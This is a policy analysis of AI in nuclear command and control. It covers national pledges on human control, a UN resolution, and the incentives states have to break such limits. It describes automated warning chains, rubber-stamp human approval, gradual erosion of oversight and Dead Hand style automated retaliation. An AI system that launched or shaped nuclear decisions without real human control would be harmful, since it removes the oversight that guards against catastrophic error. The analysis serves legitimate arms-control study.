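# Limits on AI in Nuclear Operations: Incentives to Break Agreements, and Whether Restraint Requires Verifying Rivals

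## Nuclear command and control, and where AI enters it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures, sensors and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit the order. Each of the nine states with nuclear weapons (China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) needs such a system. Much of the work is sorting sensor data, checking equipment and comparing options, and artificial intelligence (AI) can now do a fair amount of it. Several governments have said that humans will keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, but no treaty binds them to this. A limit is any rule, agreed or self-imposed, on what AI may do in nuclear operations. Its effect would depend on what happens between the first sign of an attack and a launch.

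### From sensor to launch crew

The American system is used as the example here because it has the fullest public description. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the department's handbook on nuclear matters, divides the handling of a warning into four steps. In surveillance, infrared satellites and ground radars detect and report an event. Correlation combines that report with other sensor data and intelligence. In the warning step, staff look at automated displays and speak to the sensor sites to check that the signal is valid. Assessment is the judgement of whether an attack is in progress, which the commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) makes for North America. The system looks for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, because a fault that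 affects one will probably not affect the other.

The assessment then reaches the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff through an emergency conference call. Advisers can argue for or against nuclear use, but only the president can authorise it.

*On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, follows the rest of the chain through an imagined Russian first strike. A military aide who always stays near the president carries a briefcase with war plans and communications equipment. The president proves his identity with codes on a card and chooses a prepared option or a plan that staff have adapted to the crisis. The command centre in the Pentagon, working with US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, turns the choice into a short encrypted message and sends it by several routes at once.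 Submerged submarines receive it by very low frequency radio.

Launch crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two authorised people must each confirm and act. Most American weapons also have electronic locks that open only with the right code. Hays points out that their designers meant the locks to slow the process down, which doesn't fit well with software built for speed.

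American doctrine groups all this work into five functions. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, gives their definitions, which in plainer words are:

- force management: assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the nuclear forces;
- planning: writing and revising plans for using the weapons;
- situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information on forces, possible targets and events in the world;
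- decision-making: reviewing and consulting on whether to use nuclear weapons;
- force direction: carrying out the decision, including an order to stop or to disable weapons.

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review contains much the same list in different words, such as "detection, warning, and attack characterization".

### Why the minutes matter

According to Hays, an intercontinental missile attack may give as little as 15 to 30 minutes' warning. Submarine-launched missiles, regional missiles and hypersonic weapons may leave only a few minutes. Detection, assessment, the conference call and transmission of the order all take up part of that time, and the leader has only the rest to deliberate.

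Neighbouring states can have far less time. After the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The adviser is an interested party, but even several times that long would be too short for officials to hold a conference.

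The pressure is greatest on a state that plans to launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors indicate an incoming attack but before it lands. Missile silos are at fixed locations that an enemy can map, so a leader who waits may lose the missiles in them. But launching before the attack lands means relying on the sensors alone, and nobody can disable a land-based American missile after launch.

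The alternative is to ride out the attack and then retaliate, which requires a second-strike force of nuclear weapons that can survive the attack. Missile submarines are the standard example because they are hard to find, and mobile land-based missile launchers serve the same purpose. Confidence in such a force gives a government more time to decide. A government that doubts its force would survive has a reason to fire early, and therefore to want faster warning and faster decisions.

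Sources use the term "launch under attack" differently. Su and colleagues note that the US defence and state departments tend to use it for what most people call launch on warning, which means launching missiles before any enemy warhead detonates. Hays uses it for waiting until the first detonations. The United States does not publish which course it would take, but Hays says its plans contain elements of launching on warning, launching after the first detonations and riding the attack out. The evidence on China is thinner. The United States says that China may be moving towards launch on warning, and Su and colleagues quote a retired Chinese missile officer who claims that his country can retaliate before enemy weapons land.

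### AI along the chain

Hays rates possible uses of AI in NC3 by risk. Set against the five functions, his examples fall out roughly like this:

| Function | Use of AI | Risk, as Hays rates it |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Predicting when antennas and other equipment need maintenance | Low |
| Planning | Helping to choose targets or allot forces | Medium |
| Situation monitoring | Sorting and ranking information in command centres | Medium |
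| Situation monitoring | Assessing threats with opaque or unverified models that drive launch on warning | High |
| Decision-making | Giving advice in a fast crisis that leaders treat as authoritative | High |
| Force direction | Rerouting messages and orders automatically | Medium |
| Force direction | Carrying out a strike without human authorisation or veto | High |

Two of the functions appear at more than one level. Situation monitoring includes both programs that rank incoming reports and programs that declare an attack, which differ in how much room they leave for a person to disagree. Advice to the leader varies in the same way. Hays sees value in software that simulates how an adversary might react to a move or suggests an option nobody had thought of, but his rating rises to high when people under time pressure stop treating the output as advice.

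The most commonly discussed use of AI is early-warning fusion, which merges data from many sensors into a single picture. Part of the argument for it is that if AI made the warning clearer sooner, more people could confer for longer before the president had to choose. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, distinguishes detecting a launch from judging whether it is a real threat. AI may be good at detection, but the judgment depends on the political and military situation, which AI may not interpret correctly. A government could also shorten the whole decision cycle and fire sooner instead of using the saved minutes to deliberate.

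### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of human control usually distinguish between humans in, on and out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given step unless a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, but a person can intervene to stop it. With humans out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene in time.

Each term applies to a particular step, so a single chain can mix all three arrangements. Software might merge the radar and satellite tracks with no human involvement, rank the threats while an officer watches, and then stop until the president authorises a launch. A government could truthfully describe that system as having a human in the loop, even though the president would be relying on an assessment produced by software.

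Su and colleagues find that states agree humans should keep control of nuclear decisions, but that no state has fully explained which actions this covers. They also describe American policy as stricter for nuclear weapons than for conventional ones. The policy is to keep a human in the loop for nuclear use, while the Pentagon asks only for "appropriate levels of human judgment" for autonomous conventional weapons.

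Warning time affects how much a human in the loop can do. Someone with 20 minutes can ask why the system reports an attack and wait for data from a second sensor. With two minutes, the same person can do little more than approve or refuse, and automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes approval more likely. Hays argues that nominal oversight often fails under this sort of pressure. If he is right, a human in the loop is a weaker safeguard for Pakistan, which has less warning time, than for the United States, even under an identically worded rule.

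Automated retaliation launches nuclear weapons after an attack without a new human decision at the end of the chain. People decide only beforehand, when they build the system or switch it on.

### What is known about actual use

Automation in this field dates back at least to the 1950s, when an American air-defence network used large computers to process radar data. By the 1970s, American satellites were automatically detecting the infrared signature of missile exhaust. Agahi writes that today's early-warning systems are semi-automated and still rely on human operators to interpret incoming data.

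Machine learning has come close to this part of the chain. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Agahi also reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections analysts might miss. These are development projects, so they do not show that AI output already reaches a president.

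Official and expert statements are harder to reconcile. Shanahan, an American lieutenant general, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Hays wrote four months later that Strategic Command was exploring AI to speed up human decisions, but that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to integrate it into NC3's critical decision points. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports a speech in which the command's current head, Admiral Richard Correll, listed modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems among the tasks under way. His list leaves open whether AI is being integrated into NC3 itself.

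Shanahan's claim looks too strong if NC3 includes the warning sensors and the systems that process their data, as it does in the Defense Department's own description. Software that decides which tracks are false would then be part of NC3, even if its role is modest. The claim is easier to defend if it covers only the launch decision and the launch itself.

Little public information is available about NC3 outside the United States. Su and colleagues describe it as opaque everywhere and different from country to country. In China the term refers mainly to command-and-control software, while the American definition covers a whole infrastructure. They found no direct link between AI and the early-warning systems that China and India are building. The commander of Russia's land-based missile force said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently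 impractical". He added that the AI his force was introducing for some routine operations still needed work. The United States also keeps its rules for certifying a system as fit for NC3 secret, so outsiders cannot check what standard an AI component would have to meet.

### Three things a limit could cover

"AI in nuclear operations" is too broad a subject for one rule. A limit could cover any of three things:

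1. The launch decision: whether a machine may authorise or carry out nuclear use. Automated retaliation belongs here.
2. The functions that inform the decision: early warning, threat assessment, planning, and the options and advice that reach the leader.
3. AI outside NC3 that helps find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces, or the sensors and links those forces depend on.

Predictive maintenance falls under none of these, and a limit could leave it alone.

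A rule on the launch decision covers very little of what militaries are now developing. Most of the American work just described is on functions that inform the decision, so a state could comply with the rule while letting software shape everything its leader sees.

AI outside NC3 can threaten a rival's second-strike force. Shanahan warns that if AI could reliably locate submerged submarines or mobile launchers, their owner would lose confidence in its ability to retaliate, and both sides would have more reason to strike first in a crisis. Su and colleagues cite a December 2023 trial in which Australia, Britain and the United States tested algorithms that process sonar data to track Chinese submarines. They also report that Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used AI-guided drones in 2024 and 2025 to damage Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers. A promise about who decides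 on a launch would not have covered the sonar trial or the drone attacks.

The border between informing functions and outside systems is unclear in practice. Shanahan counts more than 100 separate NC3 systems owned by the US Air Force alone, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could. An image-recognition program that spots missile launchers might help with warning one day and targeting the next. Shanahan worries that leaders may not know that AI in a neighbouring intelligence system has shaped their view of a crisis. The border around the launch decision is clearer, at least on paper.

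Each of these three raises two questions: why might a state break a limit it had accepted, and can a state keep to a limit without proof that its rivals are doing the same? The answers may differ among the three.

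## What states have promised, and what would count as breaking it

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will keep control of nuclear weapons or of the decision to use them. These pledges are political commitments without legal force. Their wording varies considerably, and a state can break its pledge only on matters the wording covers. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet from the American group the Arms Control Association, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the texts. It has no entry for Israel or North Korea.

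| Date | Who | Key wording | Covers steps that inform the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | United Kingdom, defence AI strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Unclear |
| August 2022 | United States, United Kingdom and France, joint paper | Human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
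| October 2022 | United States, Nuclear Posture Review | A human "in the loop" for the same actions | Yes |
| September 2024 | More than 60 states, REAIM Blueprint for Action | Same as the joint paper | Yes |
| November 2024 | United States and China, Biden-Xi meeting | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| Reply to a 2024 UN resolution | Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | No |
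| November 2025 | China, white paper | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Unclear |
| February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | No |
| May 2026 | United States, national report | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes |
| 2026 | Russia, national report | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |

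### Which steps the pledges cover

The United States, Britain and France submitted their joint paper to the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The paper covers actions critical to "informing" a decision, so it applies to early warning and threat assessment as well as to the launch order. The US Nuclear Posture Review covers the same actions and also applies to decisions to stop using nuclear weapons.

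The Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) repeats the sentence from the joint paper. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) lists four nuclear-armed states among its supporters: France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. China attended the summit but did not endorse the document. Pakistan has therefore accepted the wider wording, while India has promised human control only of "decisions". Pakistan may find its promise harder to keep because it has so little warning time.

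The Biden-Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Software could process the sensor data, declare an attack and rank the possible responses without breaking this promise. Pranay Vaddi, who was responsible for arms control at the US National Security Council, said in the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Nukes and AI* that Washington had tried for a couple of years to get a statement from China similar to its own. It got a simpler and narrower one. Vaddi counted it as a success that both governments put the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting, but he added, "I wouldn't call it an agreement".

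China's white paper and Russia's report are less specific. The relevant sentence in the white paper covers weapons systems in general, and its stated purpose is to prevent "unauthorized actions". The Russian report mentions strict oversight by top political and military leaders. Neither government names the steps at which a person has to act.

The American wording has changed over time. According to Su and colleagues, the United States included the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons in its February 2023 draft of a political declaration on military AI. It removed the sentence before the launch that November because talks with allies had suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". The May 2026 report restores the promise but omits the words "all actions critical to". The omission could broaden the promise, since it no longer applies only to critical actions, or weaken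 it, if one person somewhere in the warning process is enough to satisfy it. The Arms Control Association treats the report as a reaffirmation of the old policy, and the change may just be loose drafting.

Chris McGuire, the other former official on the podcast, reads the policy more narrowly than its text. In mid-2021, while working at the White House, he had suggested that the government rule out AI for nuclear decision-making. He said that people who summarise the policy as "no AI in NC3" have it badly wrong, because AI will be needed throughout the system, especially in early warning. In his view, the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president, but only for the first use. He assumes that once nuclear weapons have been launched, commanders will delegate decisions and AI may make some of them. The posture review has no such exception. McGuire was speaking for himself,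 but if a person involved in the policy reads it this way, a rival can hardly be sure how the Pentagon reads it.

### Terms that nobody has defined

The Arms Control Association takes its definition of "in the loop" from one the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012, under which a human operator must select and authorise the specific targets a weapon engages. This works for a missile, but it is less clear what it would mean for an early-warning system, which doesn't engage anything. An officer might have to approve each radar track, the merged picture, or only the final report that an attack is under way. The association found no agreed definitions among nuclear-armed states and no active talks between the major ones on how to put the principle into practice.

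Russia has objected to some of the terms that could fill this gap. In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations, it opposed putting "meaningful human control" or "forms and degree of human involvement" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. Pakistan's own pledge uses "meaningful human control". Su and colleagues suggest that future talks examine exactly how much human control is needed and set red lines for the amount and type of AI in nuclear systems. Russia's position would make it difficult to write the results into a joint text, but any government could still define the terms for its own forces.

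### The 2025 vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which Mexico drafted. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, calls it the Assembly's first attempt to address AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), demands "human control and oversight" over NC3 systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to explain voluntarily how they carry out those policies, as a confidence-building measure.

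The demand applies to NC3 as a whole, so it is wider than most national pledges. But it has no legal force, as noted in *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Mexico's delegate told the Assembly's disarmament committee that the draft proposed no new mechanism or process, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

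The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents. Six of them have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, although the United States, the United Kingdom, France, China and Pakistan had already made pledges on human control. The Indian and Russian pledges in the table followed in 2026.

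Several nuclear-armed states explained their votes:

- France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three, they then repeated their commitment on "informing and executing" decisions.
- Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves.
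- China gave reasons similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states, according to RSIS.
- Pakistan said that the text left out risks beyond NC3 and overlooked differences in how states run these systems and what they disclose.

RSIS suspects that the opponents wanted to stop even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their behaviour. This is plausible, but states with no nuclear weapons shared the complaint about benefits. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), another automatic transcript, records that Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but said the text could have better explained how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. It also regretted that the resolution did not address what human control means for nuclear weapons specifically.

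Voting against the resolution therefore did not withdraw a pledge. But the United States had become more opposed to international rules for AI. Klare notes that it supported a broader UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, arguing that it might lead to "a global governance regime".

Resolution 80/23 put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, but it is unclear whether a successor resolution followed. The Assembly's economic committee adopted a Russian text on AI governance in November 2026, but Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* quotes a Russian diplomat as saying that the text excludes military uses. Outside the Assembly, 75 states called for full human control of nuclear weapons at the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to the Indian news report *అణ్వాయుధాలు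 ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

### The Shenzhen understanding

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

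If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding is broader than the 2024 statement because it includes conventional operations. It is also vaguer. He did not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear strike would surely be a major military action. And a person could be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, for example by starting the software and reading its output.

There is little to check Bessent's account against. He said "when it says that both sides agree", which might refer to a document, but he did not identify one. Trump told NBC only that he and Xi had discussed AI and agreed that having guardrails was good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Both accounts are American, and Beijing may describe the conversation differently, since an oral understanding lets each side give its own version.

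The written declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued on 19 November does not mention AI. Global Times' *Full text* (2026) lists its four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war. The White House and the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries all published versions, and the journalist Ozimek found that they differed mainly in the order in which they listed the countries and leaders. The three leaders planned a dialogue about reducing nuclear risks, which might take up AI, but they set no timetable. Putin told reporters afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

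No binding agreement on AI in nuclear operations exists. In March 2025, Su and colleagues found no governance framework devoted to the subject. The 2026 NPT review conference has since ended without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), and the Shenzhen summit produced no treaty. The US Congress has written a related principle into domestic law, but this creates no obligation to other countries. A state that gave up human control would therefore break at most a political promise.

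How much these promises rule out is easier to see with concrete systems. The three below are hypothetical.

### A warning chain that runs by itself

Suppose software merges the satellite and radar data, classifies the result as an attack, selects a response and presents the leader with one recommendation. No officer checks any of these steps before the leader approves or rejects the recommendation.

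The Biden-Xi statement and India's pledge allow this, since a human makes the decision. Russia could argue that the leader's judgment was decisive, and China could argue that a person kept control of the weapons. But it looks like a breach under the US Nuclear Posture Review, which requires a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president. If the staff's calls to the sensor sites and the NORAD commander's assessment are critical in that sense, software that replaces both violates the requirement.

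A government defending the system could still claim that the only critical step is the leader's reading of the recommendation. It could also seat an officer at a screen with a stop button. That officer would be on the loop, which may satisfy the joint paper's "control and involvement" but not the posture review, which requires a human in the loop. Under the shorter American wording of 2026, a single officer anywhere in the chain might be enough. McGuire's reading would permit the whole arrangement, as long as the president gave the order.

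How the software presents its results also matters. A leader who sees one option and none of the underlying data can refuse it, but has little to base a refusal on. If the software showed three options and indicated that one sensor's reading conflicted with the others, the leader would have something to question. None of the pledges distinguishes between these designs.

### Approval within seconds

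In this case the system stops and waits for a person, who always approves within seconds. This formally satisfies every pledge in the table, except possibly Pakistan's, depending on what "meaningful" means. No state has promised a minimum time for deliberation or said what evidence the person must see. The closest statement is in a separate paragraph of the 2022 joint paper, which Su and colleagues quote. There the three governments support giving leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action", but they don't say how much time is sufficient.

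The main reason to distrust such quick approvals is automation bias. An operator prone to it is still in the loop but adds little to the machine's judgment. RSIS gives two reasons to expect this bias in NC3: a model's recommendation can look more objective than a human assessment, and operators under pressure may rely on it too much.

RSIS also notes that there is little data for training these systems or measuring their accuracy. This affects operators too, because people usually learn when to distrust a tool by seeing it fail, and no one has seen an early-warning system handle a real nuclear missile attack. Years of correct output in peacetime would make operators trust the software more, but would reveal little about how it performs in a war.

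The preamble to General Assembly resolution 80/23 refers to "cognitive and automation biases impacting training data and algorithmic design", which describes automation bias as a problem in how engineers build the system. The preamble also expresses concern about reduced human oversight and shorter response times, but it doesn't directly mention an officer who trusts the screen too much.

Speed alone doesn't show that an approval was empty. A president who has spent a week discussing a crisis might take only seconds to approve a step he had already thought through. Pakistan's short warning times come mostly from geography, so a rule that required ten minutes of deliberation would put Pakistan in breach even if it used no AI.

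Knowing whether people ever refuse would be more useful. A military could feed false alarms into its exercises and count how many the operators rejected. If they approved nearly all of them, the approval step would be a weak safeguard. No state has pledged to run such a test or to publish the results.

### A switch for crises

Suppose that people authorise every step in peacetime, but that in a crisis the leader can set the system to launch automatically if sensors detect nuclear explosions on the country's territory. The idea of automated retaliation is not new. Vaddi cites the Soviet system Perimeter, or Dead Hand, as an early case of automation in nuclear command.

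A leader who turns the switch approves a rule for the machine to follow, without knowing whether an attack will come or what it will look like. Nobody reviews the situation in which the machine applies that rule, so no human is in the loop at the moment of launch. A government could still argue that a human made the decision early, by turning the switch. This argument has some merit if the state's pledge covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons", because no state has said when its leader must make that decision.

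The American promise applies "in all cases" and the British one "at all times", so neither has an exception for crises. The Chinese wording is easier to reconcile with the switch, since a system the leader has turned on isn't acting without authorisation. McGuire's reading might also permit it, because an automatic reply to an enemy's nuclear attack is not the initial decision to use nuclear weapons.

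Vaddi raises a milder version of the same problem. A president might approve one broad option, after which autonomous systems already in the region would find and hit their targets without further approval. He says no American nuclear delivery system works this way today, but policymakers might see advantages in it 30 years from now. The dispute would then be about how specific an authorisation has to be.

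It is also hard to say when a state breaks its pledge. A state could design the switch, install it and test it for years while people still authorised every step. On a strict reading, it would break its pledge only when it flipped the switch, probably during a crisis, when its rivals would have very little time to respond. A pledge not to build the switch would avoid this problem, but existing pledges only require states to keep human control and don't limit what they may build.

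### Withdrawal, secret breach and erosion

Clearer wording would settle some of these cases, but a state can stop keeping even a clear pledge in more than one way.

A state can withdraw openly. The existing pledges are political statements, so a government could announce a new policy without following any treaty's notice period or exit procedure. It could also stop repeating the old policy, which is harder to interpret. The United States removed the nuclear sentence from its 2023 declaration, which an observer might have read as a retreat, but the posture review still contained the commitment, and the United States repeated it in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

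In a secret breach, a government keeps repeating the pledge while building or using something the pledge rules out. Somebody has to decide to do this, and the people who carry it out have to know at least part of what they are doing. The limit also has to be clear enough for them to recognise that they are crossing it. Most of the present texts are worded so loosely that officials could build the automated warning chain described above and sincerely believe they were keeping their country's word.

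A state can gradually erode a promise without ever deciding to break it. In an invented example, an early-warning centre first uses software to remove false tracks from a display. The software works well, so officers stop looking at what it has removed. The next version ranks the remaining tracks, and the centre cuts the night shift from five people to two because there is less to do. Some years later, the software is in effect making the assessment and an officer is reading it out. Each step would be easy to justify, and a human would be in the loop at every stage.

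Erosion can also begin outside the government. Su and colleagues think some contractors and subcontractors that make nuclear-related equipment will probably adopt AI, and they want people throughout the supply chain to be aware of the risks. A component could then contain software that no policy official had considered.

Defecting means doing what an agreement or pledge rules out, and the gradual erosion of human control fits that definition badly because nobody intends it. A government considering a secret breach can weigh what it would gain against the consequences of getting caught. If human control is eroding unnoticed, the government makes no such calculation, and a rival's threats or promises will make little difference. This could happen even to a state that sincerely wanted to keep human control. It would have to look for the problem in its own forces, for instance by checking after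 each upgrade how often officers still overruled the software.

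## What a nuclear state could gain by breaking a limit

A government may deliberately break a limit to make decisions faster, to be able to retaliate even after its leaders have died, to make rivals believe its threats, or to gain the means to find and destroy a rival's weapons. It may also break a limit because it suspects that the rival did so first. The strength of each motive depends on the state's geography, forces and style of government, and on whether it can get the benefit while keeping the violation secret.

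### Saving minutes

Software can shorten every step between the first sensor report and the launch. The time saved matters most to states near their rivals, such as India and Pakistan, and to states that plan to launch on warning.

A state can get much of the time savings from AI without taking the launch decision away from the leader. In an invented example, a missile will land in 25 minutes. Staff need 8 minutes to confirm the attack, the order needs 5 to reach the launch crews, and the leader has the remaining 12. Software that cut the staff's work to 2 minutes would give the leader 18. Replacing the leader as well would save only the time for deliberation, which faster warning is supposed to provide. So a state that wants speed has less reason to break a limit that covers only the launch decision than a limit that also covers warning and assessment.

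Lowther and McGiffin, two American specialists who had designed courses on NC3 for the US Air Force, argued in *America Needs a Dead Hand* (August 2019) that the leader had less and less time to decide how to respond to an attack. They pointed out that missiles had already cut the warning time from hours, in the days of Soviet bombers, to half an hour or less. A RAND engineer they quoted thought a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. They suggested that the president decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, pick a response and direct the forces to carry it out.

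They offered this as one of four options. The others were:

- a force that could absorb a surprise attack, for example with missiles on roads and railways instead of in silos;
- a policy of striking first once intelligence showed that an attack was coming;
- American missiles close to Russia and China, which would put those countries under the same time pressure and might bring them to negotiate.

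O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the new weapons changed little. A Russian glide vehicle, which rides up on a rocket and then steers through the atmosphere, is slower over a long distance than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives more warning. Russia's nuclear torpedo could hit a port but not an air base in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles could surprise Washington, but that had been true for decades, and some American missile submarines are always at sea. O'Brien preferred to gain time with mobile command posts and mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft. Submarines could also carry a "letter of last resort", as British ones do, telling the crew what to do if the government is gone.

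AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) takes the opposite view on glide vehicles, arguing that they manoeuvre around sensors, so defenders detect them late and have less than ten minutes to decide. Both claims may be right, because satellites would probably see the rocket's exhaust at launch, but radar might not confirm the attack until much later. A state that waits for radar confirmation would get an early alarm but still have little time to decide after the attack is confirmed.

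A faster launch would save only the defender's own missiles and wouldn't stop the incoming ones, though it might discourage an attack if the enemy knew about it. A state with submarines at sea, such as the United States, already has much of that protection, so it has less to gain from speed than a state that depends on land-based missiles.

Lowther (2019) complained in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that critics had attacked a straw man and demanded perfection from AI but not from people. He and McGiffin described the design more fully in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, five years after the first article. A newly elected president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the warning and show the president which earlier choice best fitted the attack.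 In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a response and authorise the launch itself. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would step in if they did not.

This safeguard works against the purpose of the system. The algorithms would be most likely to disagree when the evidence was ambiguous or sensors had failed, and a person would then have to take over with even less time. If the evidence was clear enough for the algorithms to agree, a president in manual mode could also decide fairly quickly.

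### Retaliating after the leaders are dead

An enemy might try to prevent retaliation by killing the few people who can order it, which strategists call decapitation. A state that fears this can arrange for its weapons to launch without an order from them. The fear is likely to be greatest where only one person can order a launch, the capital is close to enemy missiles and the communication links are fragile. The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Soviet system, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear decapitation in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to station Pershing II missiles in Europe.

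The Soviet answer was Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described it from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed key details. In his account it worked like this:

1. The General Staff sent a message containing part of the unlock codes to a radio station near Moscow. This switched the station on.
2. Instruments watched for a break in communications with the General Staff and for nuclear explosions nearby.
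3. If they registered both, the station formed a launch order and sent it through a buried antenna to special rockets as far as 600 miles away.
4. These rockets flew over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and transmitted the order to the nuclear missiles below, which could fire without any action by local crews.

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked a test in which a command rocket took off from Kapustin Yar and relayed a launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a target area in Kamchatka. The claim that the rockets and the radio relay existed is therefore well supported. The dispute is about whether a person had to act before the launch order went out.

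Blair writes that a small team at the station carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes an official in a protected bunker who received the authority to launch and could presumably have refused to use it. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union considered a version in which a computer alone would give the order, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead Our Autonomous Doomsday*, which draws on Hoffman's book.

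Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, said in a 1993 interview that he and his subordinates had designed such a trigger. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995), a study for the Pentagon, includes a summary of the interview. His design used seismic, light and radiation sensors to launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or cut off. His director and a senior party official approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it, evidently after he became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, and Surikov said that the trigger "was never realized".

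The Soviet Union probably fielded the rockets and the radio network but kept people in the bunker. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* compares Perimeter to an American system of communications rockets, which also needed someone to decide to use it. This reading is uncertain because Surikov's account comes from an interviewer's notes, and the 1984 test, as Blair describes it, demonstrated the relay without showing whether sensors could trigger it. The bunker crew may also have had little choice if their orders were to launch once the conditions were met.

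Russian officers have said that Perimeter still exists. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* quotes the commander of the missile forces as saying in 2011 that it was on "combat duty", and a former commander as saying in 2018 that it had "even been improved". These remarks don't show how much of it is now automatic.

North Korea has written a similar idea into law. The law on nuclear forces that its parliament adopted in September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un all decision-making power over nuclear weapons. It also provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers the command and control system. The text does not mention AI, and officers with standing orders could carry out the strike. North Korea has reason to fear decapitation, because South Korea has said openly that it would target the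 North's leadership in a war. North Korea has no pledge of human control on record, so automating the strike might not break any promise.

A state can also guard against decapitation by delegating launch authority to people. Blair writes that American commanders had the authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear detonations on American soil. Such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. A person still decides whether to retaliate, so a government that trusts its officers gains little by automating the decision.

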